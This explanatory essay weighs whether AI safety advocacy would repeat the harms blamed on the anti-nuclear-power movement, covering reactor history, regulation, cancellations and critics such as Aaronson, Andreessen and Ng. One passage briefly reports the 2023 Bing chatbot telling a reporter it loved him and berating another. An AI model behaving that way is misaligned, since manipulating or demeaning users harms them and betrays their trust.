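# Would AI safety advocacy repeat the harms of the anti-nuclear-power movement?

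## What are the two movements being compared?

AI safety advocacy is the organised effort to regulate, slow or pause AI development because advanced AI may cause a catastrophe. Some of its critics liken it to the anti-nuclear-power movement, which began campaigning against civilian reactors in the late 1960s. They argue that anti-nuclear campaigners scared the public away from a clean source of electricity and left it burning coal, and that people who now want limits on AI will deprive the world of something just as valuable.

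### How a reactor works and how it fails

A nuclear power plant uses heat from fission, the splitting of uranium atoms in the reactor's core, to boil water. The steam turns a turbine, which drives a generator. Fission also releases neutrons, which split more atoms and keep the reaction going. All commercial reactors in the United States use ordinary water both to carry heat out of the core and to slow the neutrons, which sustains the reaction, according to the Department of Energy's *Nuclear 101*. Operators push control rods into the core to slow the reaction and pull them out to speed it up.

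A reactor needs cooling even after the control rods stop the chain reaction, because the fragments of split atoms are radioactive and their decay keeps heating the fuel. If the cooling fails for long enough, the fuel melts. Radioactive material can then escape through the metal tubes around the fuel, the steel vessel around the core and, in the worst case, the gas-tight containment shell that encloses the reactor. Even a plant that never has an accident produces spent fuel, which somebody has to store and which stays dangerous for many thousands of years.

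The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency under five commissioners, is responsible for guarding against all this in the United States. It licenses reactors, writes their safety rules and stations inspectors at every plant. Its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), had been responsible since 1954 for both promoting nuclear power and protecting the public from it. In *Three Mile Island*, the NRC's own historian, Walker (2004), finds some truth both in opponents' complaints that the AEC was too soft on the industry and in companies' complaints that its demands were unreasonable. By late 1973 even the AEC's chairman wanted the two jobs separated, and industry representatives hoped that an independent regulator would issue licences faster. Congress created the NRC through the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 and gave it only the job of protecting the public. Its mandate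 and its relations with the executive branch have since shifted again. *The transformation of the NRC*, in Nuclear News, reports that 2025 brought more change than any comparable period in four decades.

Three accidents come up whenever people argue about reactors.

- **Three Mile Island.** On March 28, 1979, a relief valve stuck open at a plant in Pennsylvania, and operators who believed it was shut cut back the emergency cooling water until part of the core melted. The roughly 2 million people nearby received an average extra dose of about 1 millirem, a sixth of a chest X-ray, with no detectable effect on health, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*.
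- **Chernobyl.** On April 26, 1986, a reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a test and burned for days, and the wind carried radioactive material across much of Europe. The director of the Chernobyl Tissue Bank puts the likely deaths at no more than 160, according to a partisan pro-nuclear essay, Palladium's *How America Lost the Atomic Age*, while calculations that assume some harm from even the smallest dose run to thousands or tens of thousands.
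- **Fukushima.** On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three cores melted. Palladium attributes around 1,600 deaths to the chaotic evacuation of hospital patients and old people, and counts 167 people, all plant workers or contractors, who received more than 100 millisieverts (natural background radiation usually gives 1.5 to 3.5 a year).

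### The campaigns against reactors

Fear of nuclear reactors grew largely out of fear of nuclear weapons. In the 1950s, American, Soviet and British weapons tests scattered radioactive fallout over people far from the test sites, and scientists argued publicly about whether small doses of radiation were harmful. Walker traces later unease about power plants to that debate. The 1963 treaty against testing in the atmosphere largely ended the public debate, but people kept worrying about low doses of radiation. Residents of New York and California were already fighting specific reactors in the early 1960s, and a wider movement took shape as utilities ordered dozens of plants at the end of the decade.

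Campaigners against reactors targeted utilities and their regulator, while campaigners against weapons targeted governments and their arsenals. Some people did both. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1968, first appealed for science to turn away from weapons and then took up reactor safety. Much of the public conflated the two subjects. In a 1975 Harris poll, 39 percent of respondents believed that a failure at a power plant could produce a massive nuclear explosion. This was impossible because only about 3 percent of the uranium in reactor fuel at the time was the fissionable kind, and a uranium bomb needs 80 percent or more.

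The campaigners' main case did not depend on that mistake. They argued that a core could melt and release enough radiation to kill tens of thousands of people, and that such a complex machine was bound to be vulnerable to human error. Nobody had found a satisfactory way to dispose of the waste. Experts expected future reactors to run on plutonium, which terrorists might steal to make a bomb. Plants were also unreliable, usually producing 50 to 60 percent of their potential output in the mid-1970s, and David Comey, one of the industry's most formidable opponents, thought that making them safe would make them too expensive to compete. Some critics also claimed that routine emissions would kill thousands of people, which most radiation specialists rejected. Distrust of the AEC, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, made all of these claims easier to believe. Defenders of the technology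 acknowledged some risks. Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, called nuclear power a "Faustian bargain" and thought it well worth making.

Opponents of nuclear power never agreed on what they wanted. In 1974 Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate who became the movement's best-known voice, demanded a moratorium on all construction and the quickest possible shutdown of existing plants. At Nader's conference that year, the audience groaned when Henry Kendall, a physicist who led the Union of Concerned Scientists, said he preferred sharp restrictions and a gradual phase-out. Comey said that reactors could probably be made safe but were nowhere near safe yet.

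Their methods were just as varied. Lawyers intervened in licensing hearings and questioned the industry's engineers at length. Others sued, and in the 1971 Calvert Cliffs case environmental groups won a ruling that the AEC had to weigh each plant's environmental effects under the new National Environmental Policy Act. The AEC suspended licensing while it rewrote its procedures. In May 1977 about two thousand protesters occupied the construction site at Seabrook, New Hampshire, and police arrested more than fourteen hundred of them. Campaigners also backed ballot measures to restrict nuclear power. Seven states voted on such measures in 1976 and all seven rejected them, California by two to one. Montana, which had no reactors, approved sharp restrictions two years later.

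At least one leading campaigner intended these campaigns partly to raise the nuclear industry's costs. Michael McCloskey, executive director of the Sierra Club, a large environmental group, said in 1974 that stressing the hazards would supply "a rationale for increasing regulation" and add to the industry's costs. Palladium treats such remarks as proof that safety was a pretext for a deeper hostility to growth. A few quotations are weak evidence for that claim about such a mixed movement, but McCloskey's remark does show that not everyone in it wanted safer reactors.

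### AI safety advocacy in late 2026

AI safety advocates worry most that companies will build superintelligence, AI that surpasses people in every kind of thinking, and lose control of it, which they say could at worst kill everyone. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky began warning of such risks in the early 2000s, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent AI researchers, now have similar concerns, according to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*.

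For most of the AI safety movement's history, its advocates worked inside AI companies, government and think tanks, a strategy that Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes as an "inside game". Their demands were modest compared with those of the Seabrook protesters. They wanted developers to test their models for dangerous abilities, disclose what they found and let outsiders check. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 included disclosure requirements. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 added more and also required red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. President Trump rescinded the order, and by late 2025 the EU was preparing to weaken and delay its law.

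Licensing would go further by requiring a developer to get a government's permission before training or releasing a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time), much as a utility needs the NRC's permission to run a reactor. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed a licensing agency to a US Senate panel in May 2023.

Some advocates go beyond licensing and want development to stop, but they differ about the terms. In March 2026, the group Stop the AI Race asked for a conditional pause, in which every chief executive would publicly commit to halting frontier development if every other laboratory did the same. SFist's *A 'Stop the AI Race' Rally and Protest Planned Saturday* (2026) pointed out that this would have to include the Chinese companies. By November the group was asking for a treaty. About 150 people gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters to call on the United States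 and China to ban superintelligence, according to Enikos' *«Stop The AI Race»*, a Greek news report. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, had already published a draft agreement modelled on the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Another group, Stop AI, wants to end the industry altogether.

PauseAI and Stop AI also differ over tactics. PauseAI, which drew hundreds of people to a protest in London in November, forbids its members to use civil disobedience. *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026) reports that Guido Reichstadter helped found Stop AI partly because he wanted to use it, and that in September 2025 he spent 30 days on hunger strike outside the offices of the AI company Anthropic. AI protests are still small. Seabrook alone drew more than ten times as many people as the November rally in San Francisco.

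Some of these campaigners take the movement against nuclear weapons as their precedent. The Nation's *Freeze AI!* holds up the campaign that grew from Randall Forsberg's 1980 call for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons together. About a million people marched for it in New York in 1982. Rothman (2026), in *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, was unimpressed by the choice. The distinction matters here because a critic who says "anti-nuclear" may mean either the campaign for a bilateral weapons freeze or a local fight against a power station, and the two had different goals.

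The advocates' sharpest opponents are the accelerationists, who hold that companies should develop AI as fast as possible and that most restraint does more harm than good. Faster development also has large financial backing. Leading the Future, a network of political funds that supports candidates with a "pro-AI agenda", started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, according to Transformer. Not every donor to such a fund is an accelerationist, since a company can oppose a regulation for commercial reasons.

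Accelerationists often accuse safety advocates of following the precautionary principle, the rule that a society should restrict a technology until its developer shows it to be safe. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments adopted a weaker version, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. Unlike the stronger rule, this version does not call for stopping a project just because evidence of its safety is lacking.

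AI safety proposals fall on both sides of that line. In October 2025 more than 850 public figures and researchers asked for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and a scientific consensus that people could build and control it safely, according to *Peste 850 de oameni de știință cer interzicerea dezvoltării superinteligenţei artificiale*, a Romanian news report. Such a ban follows the strong principle, though only for one kind of AI. A law that only requires companies to publish their test results does not follow that principle, because a company may release its model without proving that it is safe.

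### Other opponents of AI

Many people dislike AI without being safety advocates in this sense. They fear for their jobs or for children who confide in chatbots, or they object to the electricity and water that data centres use, or to having a data centre next door. In an NBC survey that Understanding AI cites, 46 percent of Americans had a negative impression of AI and 26 percent a positive one, but those figures don't show how many expect it to kill people. Some opponents dismiss the talk of extinction as industry hype, and some safety advocates think the complaints about water are greatly exaggerated. Residents who have kept a data centre out of their neighbourhood may have no further interest in AI.

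Politicians and campaigners have reasons to blur these differences. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to ban data centre construction until Congress passed comprehensive AI legislation, and Sanders spoke of the economy, privacy and human survival together. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, paid for an $8 million advertising campaign for regulation. *'Protect what's human'* (Combs, 2026) describes two of the advertisements, which are about growing up and the hands that built America, not extinction. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, the call for a protest on October 20, 2026, lists Stop the AI Race as a partner alongside a nurses' union, climate campaigners and Food & Water Watch.

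## Who makes the charge, and what exactly does it claim?

### The statements of 2023

In February 2023, Microsoft had just added a chat mode to its search engine, Bing, using a GPT language model from the AI company OpenAI. The chatbot told a New York Times reporter that it loved him and berated a Washington Post reporter, and many people were outraged. In *Should GPT exist?*, Scott Aaronson concluded that such models should exist. Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, was then spending a year at OpenAI working on the theory of AI safety (Filan, 2023).

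Aaronson called himself a "moderate" on AI safety. He argued against two camps that, by his account, generally despise each other. One worries about bias, misinformation and corporate greed, and the other about the destruction of all life on earth. He thought both seemed to be converging on the view that companies should shut generative AI down or keep it from the public.

Aaronson compared them with the campaigners who fought nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s, an example he said he thought about constantly. Those campaigners believed they were saving the world from weapons proliferation, meltdowns and radioactive waste, and he had never read of one who had any doubts. In his account, they tied nuclear power up in bureaucracy and kept driving up its cost, reasoning that a reactor cheap enough to compete could not be safe enough. He said the world burned more fossil fuel as a result, and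 he blamed that for today's climate catastrophe.

Aaronson then qualified the story with a whimsical example. There might be "another twist", he wrote, if global warming turned out to be the only thing holding off an ice age, in which case the campaigners would have saved civilisation after all. Because people have been so wrong about such things, he refuses to endorse anyone's detailed scenario for AI, whether it ends in utopia or extinction. His argument therefore doesn't support accelerationists who are certain that AI will turn out well.

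Aaronson leaned towards letting development continue. A hundred million people had signed up for ChatGPT, and he knew of no deaths. He also feared that if advocates treated every rude chatbot as a dangerous failure, the public would soon stop listening to them. He might accept some risk of existential catastrophe (human extinction or a comparably irreversible loss) in return for answers to all of humanity's greatest questions, but only up to 2 percent. Someone who shares that limit but puts the risk at 10 percent should want AI development stopped, at least if knowledge is the only benefit.

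The next month, more than a thousand people signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in building models more powerful than the newest GPT. In *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, Aaronson asked the signatories whether their reasoning would also have justified stopping the printing press, radio, aeroplanes or the internet, and how they would know that it was safe to resume. He did not rule out joining them, and said that one major human tragedy caused by a generative model might change his mind.

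Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, is much less tentative. In 2023 he discussed AI with the investor Joe Lonsdale at a University of Austin programme called Forbidden Courses, and Lonsdale published the conversation as *Marc Andreessen and the Case for AI Optimism*. Andreessen said that the precautionary principle "did not work well for the technology it was invented for" and that applying it to AI would be another catastrophic mistake. Benzinga's *Marc Andreessen Thinks Repeating This Nuclear Power Mistake Will Be Catastrophic* interpreted this as a reference to the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. He almost certainly meant nuclear power stations, because he soon made the same claim about them in writing.

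On October 16, Andreessen (2023) wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that people had invented the precautionary principle to prevent the large-scale use of civilian nuclear power. He called this "perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in my lifetime". He offered no evidence for that origin, and in place of endnotes he listed "patron saints" to read. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, made a milder and better-supported complaint. It found several cases in energy policy where precaution had served to justify decisions that arguably came from politics and existing perceptions of risk. It advised introducing new technologies gradually and learning from experience, whereas Andreessen wants to abandon the principle altogether.

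The manifesto also contains his best-known claim about AI, that any slowdown will cause deaths and that letting people die for lack of AI is "a form of murder". His targets go far beyond the people who want a pause, and he lists existential risk, sustainability, tech ethics, risk management and "trust and safety" among the names for a sixty-year campaign against technology and life. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) read him charitably, as objecting to reasonable ideas that people had taken too far, but pointed out that anyone who finds reasonable rules obstructive could use his argument to justify resisting them. Fortune (2023) accused him of attacking straw men and asked whether anyone was seriously trying to slow AI in science and medicine, though it conceded that a few people see no good in AI at all.

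Andreessen gave a fuller version of the nuclear argument to a sympathetic interviewer, James Pethokoukis, in *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*. He said President Nixon called for a thousand new nuclear plants and also created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which then approved no new plant for 40 years. But he put Nixon's deadline at 1980 in the interview and at 2000 in the manifesto, and Congress created the commission. He warned that the same kind of fearmongering had now reached computers and software, which he said had escaped it for decades because microchips are too small to frighten anyone.

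Andreessen's moral argument draws on Frédéric Bastiat, the nineteenth-century economist who distinguished between the effects of a policy that people see and those they don't. Nobody notices a patient who dies because a drug doesn't exist yet, but to Andreessen that death matters as much as a shooting. He made the same point about energy. Millions of people die every year from the smoke of wood and other biomass burned at home, and he blamed the failure to bring them modern energy. Those deaths are weak evidence about reactors in particular, because a gas stove or electricity from a coal plant would also get the smoke out of the house.

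### The statements of 2026

Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and entrepreneur, instead blames oil companies. In his letter *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (Ng, 2026), published the week the White House proposed a national framework for AI legislation, he wrote that they worked for years to make people afraid of nuclear energy. He said exaggerated concerns then stifled it, leading to millions of premature deaths from air pollution and a massive increase in carbon dioxide emissions. He asked readers not to let overblown concerns about AI similarly harm the people who would benefit from faster development.

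Ng exempted people who sincerely believe that AI may cause human extinction. He disagrees with them deeply but respects their honesty. He objects to organisations that survey the public to find whatever message will turn it against AI. He cited a large study by a British group, which found that warnings of extinction had largely failed and that warnings about AI in warfare and harm to the environment worked better. Warnings about job losses and harm to children also moved people to act. He accused politicians and lobbyists of spreading such messages, along with large AI companies that call AI dangerous in order to block free open-source competitors.

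If oil companies created the fear of nuclear power, their counterparts today are businesses that want to hold back a rival, and a volunteer who marches with PauseAI is, at worst, like someone the oil companies fooled. Ng gave no source for the claim about oil companies, and it leaves out much of what happened in the 1970s, when physicists, lawyers and local residents had their own reasons for opposing reactors. From it he concluded that Congress should stop individual states from limiting AI development, because one badly written state law could stifle development across the country.

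Several conservative and pro-growth writers also made the comparison in 2026, most of them in articles about data centres. The Washington Examiner's *Leave your AI panic next to yesterday's nuclear power opposition* objects to bills for a federal moratorium on building data centres. Its writer takes the nuclear history from a newsletter by the Rational Optimist Society. According to the newsletter, the United States went from one reactor in 1957 to 112 by 1990, and then bureaucrats raised the cost of atomic energy ninefold and approved no new plant for 30 years. The writer adds that this ceded nuclear dominance to China and that America could now do the same with AI.

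The same writer suspects that China is stirring up the opposition, and cites a network of roughly 200,000 fake accounts that the social media company X uncovered. By the article's count, only 200 of those accounts were meant to slow American AI, which is poor evidence that China explains a backlash of this size.

Other writers argue that the two causes share their supporters. Flanakin (2026), in the October 13 Townhall column *American Nuclear Runs Through Anti-Nuke, Anti-AI Roadblocks*, treats opposition to reactors and opposition to AI as joint obstacles to American nuclear energy. Pethokoukis told Andreessen in 2023 that some of the "exact same people" opposed nuclear power and wanted to pause AI. In *The axis of US decline*, a later issue of his newsletter Faster, Please!, he pointed to the Sierra Club, which still opposes nuclear energy unequivocally, but noted that it had not signed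 a letter in which some two hundred environmental groups demanded a halt to new data centres. Another newsletter, Public, named Senator Bernie Sanders, who helped close a nuclear plant in Vermont and now wants a moratorium on data centres.

Sanders is the better example, because he also talks about AI as a danger to human survival. But someone who was wrong about reactors can still be right about AI. Most safety advocates who worked inside companies and think tanks for years also have no connection to the Sierra Club or the fight over the Vermont plant.

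### Who has a stake in the answer

Andreessen has the most money at stake. He co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, which Nucleation Capital's *Marc Andreessen's Pronuclear Techno-Optimism* (2023) described as a $35 billion venture capital firm, and when the manifesto appeared he sat on the board of Meta, which develops AI. His firm also helps fund Leading the Future, a network that supports candidates who favour AI. Nucleation Capital, which itself invests in nuclear companies, guessed that Andreessen Horowitz might soon invest in fission too, because a member of Andreessen's team had published a long analysis of how to expand nuclear power two days after the manifesto. Andreessen Horowitz still promotes the argument, and on January 1, 2026 it reposted a podcast about the manifesto, Horowitz and Andreessen (2023), *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*.

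Ng runs AI Fund, which builds new AI companies and has more than $370 million in backing, according to its *Media Kit*. He is also chief executive of Landing AI and founder of DeepLearning.AI, according to his AI Fund biography. Small companies like these would gain from the freedom to use open-source models, which he defends in his letter.

Aaronson was working at OpenAI when he defended its products. He said he was speaking only for himself, and reported that many people there had discussed slowing down or even argued for it. The Washington Examiner's writer accuses politicians of playing on voters' fears of AI to get elected. That motive may well exist, but it has no bearing on whether the fears are justified. Andreessen's financial interest likewise has no bearing on whether he is right, but it is a good reason to check his account of the history, especially since neither he nor Ng supplied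 any evidence for their accounts.

### The argument step by step

The critics disagree about what stalled nuclear power. Aaronson blames activists, Andreessen blames the precautionary principle and the regulator, Ng blames oil companies, and the Washington Examiner's writer blames bureaucrats. To count against AI safety advocacy, the argument has to start with campaigners, because safety advocates are campaigners. Its premises follow, each with the question that decides it.

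1. Campaigners stalled nuclear power. Would utilities have built many more reactors if nobody had campaigned against them, or would high costs and weak demand for electricity have stopped them anyway?
2. The campaigners' fears were exaggerated. How does the harm that reactors have actually done compare with the harm that campaigners predicted?
3. What replaced the missing reactors did more harm. How many people died from the coal and other fuels that utilities burned instead, and how much did those fuels warm the climate?
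4. AI safety advocacy resembles the anti-nuclear-power movement in the ways that matter. Is the danger from AI the same kind of danger as a reactor accident, would slower AI cost people as much as missing reactors did, and is the campaign against data centres a repeat of the campaign against power stations?
5. So AI safety advocacy will probably do net harm. Have governments regulated AI in the way that the nuclear precedent predicts, and can safety advocates design rules that avoid the nuclear outcome?

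Premises 1 and 3 have to be multiplied together. If coal did enormous harm but campaigners caused only a tenth of the shortfall in reactors, they caused a tenth of that harm. How much blame they deserve is a separate question. One reader replied to Aaronson that most activists of the time must have expected fossil fuels to run out soon, and so could not have foreseen the consequences. That would excuse the activists, but it would not weaken the argument much, because a well-meaning movement can do just as much damage.

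Premise 4 is the most open to dispute. The first three premises, if true, show that one movement misjudged one technology. To apply the lesson to AI, a critic has to identify something the two movements share other than being wrong about the danger, since the critic is trying to prove that AI safety advocates are wrong about it. Aaronson does this by treating an observable trait, the campaigners' complete certainty, as a warning sign. But one example can't show that people who are completely certain are usually wrong, and many AI safety advocates speak in probabilities.

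An opponent can also reject premise 4. According to Aaronson, Eliezer Yudkowsky and those who agree with him would argue that AI differs from every earlier technology because it could become to people what people are to orangutans. Aaronson did not share their confidence, but he found the position consistent.

Premise 5 also doesn't follow from the others if the possible losses differ greatly in size. A movement could exaggerate, raise costs and delay useful products, and still do net good if it removed even a small risk of extinction. Scott Alexander made a related argument in a reply to Aaronson on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that nobody should stake everything even on a good bet.

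### Three versions of the argument

People who invoke nuclear power against AI safety advocacy often make one of three arguments, and evidence against one may not weaken the others.

The argument from track record is that fears about new technologies usually turn out to be wrong, so fears about AI probably will too. It relies on a reference class, a set of similar past cases, which need not include nuclear power. Pande (2023), a partner at Andreessen's firm, used electricity and cars, and predicted that in 30 years people would be as glad of AI as they are of those technologies. Aaronson's question about the printing press rests on the same idea.

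The argument depends on which technologies AI is compared to. Pande chose electricity and cars, which people kept and came to depend on, so the fears about them look foolish. Aaronson admitted an exception, nuclear weapons, which governments restrict heavily because they can kill millions of people. Safety advocates think AI belongs with the exceptions. Electricity and cars are also poor evidence about the harm of giving in to fear, because people built them anyway. Nuclear power is more useful to the critics because, in their account, the people who feared it won.

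The argument from substitution is that holding a technology back can also harm people, because they use something else or go without, and either may be worse. Andreessen's unseen patients and the air pollution deaths in Ng's letter are examples. This version of the charge depends on comparing two risks, and doesn't require fears to be wrong in general. A reactor that might melt down can still be safer than a coal plant that certainly pollutes.

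With AI, the substitute is less obvious. Andreessen worries that people will go without AI and die of diseases it could have cured. The Washington Examiner's writer worries that China will build the AI instead. Both would be losses, but they can't both happen in full. If Chinese companies continue at the same speed, they may well develop the missing medicines themselves, and America would then lose mainly power and money by pausing. The medicines would fail to appear only if the pause held elsewhere too.

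The third argument is that rules and agencies grow beyond what their creators wanted, because officials add safety requirements and seldom remove them. This tendency is known as the regulatory ratchet. The NRC may be an example, since the industry had hoped it would issue licences faster, but Andreessen blames it for stopping new plants altogether. Aaronson raised a similar worry about AI when he asked why the precautionary principle would not apply forever. The strong form of the principle leaves the burden of proof with the developer, so a regulator can always ask for more proof. Matthew Barnett's forecast that a pause on AI could become indefinite fits this argument.

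Someone who thinks AI might kill everyone can still accept the institutional argument, because they may doubt that a licensing agency would reduce the danger. The argument is much stronger against proposals that let officials withhold permission, such as a licensing agency or an open-ended pause, than against a law that only makes companies publish their test results. A legislature could later add to such a law, however.

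Someone can support nuclear power and accept only some of these arguments. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, quotes an expert named Guerra who favours nuclear energy but worries about the current push to speed up reactor licensing with language models. Guerra says nuclear energy is safe "because we make it safe", through long licensing work and by learning from whatever goes wrong. A person with those views can accept the argument from substitution and regret every reactor that a coal plant replaced. But they would reject the argument from institutions, at least as a general rule, because they credit licensing with the industry's good record. They would also find the argument from track record weak. If reactors are safe because engineers and regulators took the possibility of accidents seriously, the good record does not show that the original fears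 were foolish.

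## Did the anti-nuclear movement stall nuclear power?

Campaigners are to blame for the coal that utilities burned only to the extent that they kept utilities from building reactors. American utilities largely stopped ordering reactors in the mid-1970s. Construction costs were rising, money was hard to raise, demand for electricity was growing more slowly than forecast, and safety rules kept changing. Campaigners influenced only some of these conditions.

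### Orders, cancellations and costs in the United States

America's first commercial nuclear plant joined the grid in 1957. Utilities ordered more than fifty plants over the next decade and another 196 by 1974, according to The New Atlantis' *A Nuclear Renaissance?*, and the Atomic Energy Commission predicted as many as a thousand by 2000. The manufacturers General Electric and Westinghouse had encouraged the rush with "turnkey" contracts, under which they built a plant for a fixed price and paid for any overrun themselves. Costs didn't fall with experience as the two companies had expected, and they lost more than a billion dollars in the mid-1960s.

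The manufacturers kept quiet about the losses and switched to contracts that made the utility pay whatever the plant cost. Utilities used the old prices as a guide and kept ordering plants. In the early 1970s they began to find that new plants cost more than twice the predicted amount. The two companies received 115 orders from 1970 to 1974 and only 13 from 1975 to 1978.

Utilities also gave up on plants they had already ordered. In the second half of 1974 they deferred about half of their nuclear projects because of worsening finances and lower forecasts of demand, according to a government report quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*. By the end of 1982 they had cancelled 100 reactors, or 45 percent of the nuclear capacity they had ever ordered, after spending about $10 billion on them, according to the federal Energy Information Administration's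 *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983). About 40 percent of American cancellations came before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, according to Koomey, Hultman and Grubler's *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"* (2016). The accident therefore can't have started the decline, though it may have made it much worse.

The plants that utilities did finish took longer and cost more. Pielke (2026), in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, puts construction times at 40 to 60 months for plants completed in the 1960s and 150 to 200 months for the same types of reactor by the late 1970s. Over the same period, "overnight" costs, which exclude interest, rose from about $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity to nearly $11,000, in 2010 dollars.

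The Washington Examiner's claim that bureaucrats made atomic energy nine times as expensive probably comes from construction costs. *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, reports that reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much to build as those begun in the 1960s. The price of their electricity did not necessarily rise as much.

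Only two American reactors begun since 1978 have come into service, units 3 and 4 at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Together they cost about $35 billion. Pielke estimates their overnight cost at $7,730 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars, which is less than that of the most expensive plants of the 1980s but more than seven times the cost in the 1960s.

Andreessen's complaint that the NRC approved no new plant for 40 years is misleading, because a regulator can't approve plants nobody wants to build. In 1984, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment described nuclear power as an option "that no electric utility would seriously consider". Regulation may still have been why utilities lost interest.

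### How the regulatory ratchet works

In the 1970s a utility needed one permit to start building a reactor and a separate licence to start running it. By the time it applied for the licence, it had spent most of the money, so it could not easily refuse new demands. Regulators could not promise to keep the rules unchanged during construction. Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) explain in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* that citizens can still protest between a plant's approval and its completion, and that officials often introduce new requirements during that time.

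Officials also have lopsided incentives. People blame the regulator when a reactor melts down, but not when the high cost of a reactor leads a utility to burn coal instead. Congress gave the NRC only the job of protecting the public, and Josiah Neeley of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told The New Atlantis that the agency would not see the permanent absence of new plants as a failure. Neeley is a critic, but his point follows from the mandate. An agency that is held responsible only for accidents has little reason to drop a requirement once it is in force.

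The most criticized safety rule is a standard known as ALARA. Since 1971, it has required American operators to keep people's exposure to radiation "as low as reasonably achievable", which means going as far below the legal dose limit as is practical. Works in Progress' *Taming the stars* (2023) argues that this rule can absorb any saving. If engineers found a way to make nuclear electricity cheaper than electricity from coal, the company could afford more shielding or backup equipment. A further reduction in dose would then be "reasonably achievable", and the regulator could ask for it until the saving was gone. The standard also tightens whenever energy is expensive but doesn't loosen when prices fall.

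ALARA's wording does not require this. It tells regulators to consider the economics of an improvement in relation to its public health benefits, and a regulator who did so would not demand millions in spending for a trivial reduction in dose. The complaint is therefore about how officials apply the rule. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) disputes criticisms of the rule. ALARA also covers only radiation doses, and much of the extra expense had other causes.

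The best-documented expense was changing plants that were already half built. The number of federal guides to acceptable design and construction grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978, according to research by Charles Komanoff that Pielke cites. Officials often applied new guides to plants under construction, and crews sometimes had to tear out and redo finished work. The 1971 Calvert Cliffs ruling, which environmental groups won against the AEC, led to revised rules that affected 88 reactors that were being permitted, built or licensed.

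After Three Mile Island, the NRC issued no operating licences for ten months and required each plant to have an approved evacuation plan before it could be licensed. Reactors under construction when the accident happened had a median overnight cost 2.8 times that of earlier ones and took 2.2 times as long to build. Pielke attributes the increase in cost to regulation. Regulation probably explains some of it, but plants already behind schedule in 1979 were more likely to be unfinished when the accident happened, so the later group included many projects that were already in trouble. One exception was the St. Lucie 2 reactor in Florida, which took only six years to build and cost $3,100 per kilowatt, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*.

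Delay adds interest because a utility borrows to build a plant and earns nothing from it until it opens. Suppose a utility borrows a total of $1 billion for construction at 10 percent a year, in equal instalments at the end of each year. Interest adds about $220 million if construction takes five years and about $780 million if it takes twelve. A lawsuit or new rule can therefore ruin a project through delay, even if it doesn't change the reactor.

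Some of the new rules addressed real problems. The Energy Information Administration found that fifteen years of running reactors had revealed many unforeseen safety and health problems, which the regulatory process was not ready to handle efficiently. A regulator that learned of a dangerous flaw in 1975 could hardly ignore it in plants due to open in 1978. The ratchet caused requirements to accumulate, but that doesn't mean most of them were unnecessary.

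### Demand, money and management

Utilities reported to the Energy Information Administration why they had cancelled those 100 reactors, often giving several reasons for a single reactor.

| Reason utilities gave | Reactors it helped to cancel |
|---|---|
| Lower forecasts of demand | about half |
| Trouble raising money | 44 (the only reason for 5) |
| Changing or uncertain regulation | 37 (never the only reason) |
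| Other sources of power had become cheaper | 18 |
| A state refused to certify the plant | 6 |

Demand for electricity grew much more slowly after 1974 than before, which gave utilities a reason to cancel reactors they had ordered to meet expected demand. *Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (1980), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, lists slower demand growth first among five causes of delay and cancellation, followed by the difficulty of financing construction and then by slow and uncoordinated regulation.

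Financing was hard for the whole industry. Investor-owned utilities raised about 30 percent of their capital from outside in the early 1960s, and by the early 1980s that share had risen to more than half. Most utility shares were selling for well below book value, so every new issue hurt existing shareholders. Reactors were affected most because they took longer to build, cost more and were more likely to exceed their budgets. Between 1972 and 1982, utilities cancelled only 39 fossil-fuel generating units, whose combined capacity was about a fifth of that of the cancelled reactors.

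These stated reasons are imperfect evidence. An executive who has lost $500 million on a project would rather blame a forecast or a regulator than his own staff, and the Energy Information Administration warned that the reasons cited were not necessarily the real ones. It found that the industry's own forecasts were consistent with weak demand as an explanation. It also concluded that regulation alone was not enough to justify a cancellation, although regulation could lengthen construction and raise costs until coal looked cheaper. Regulation may therefore have contributed to some of the cancellations that utilities attributed to financial problems or cheaper alternatives.

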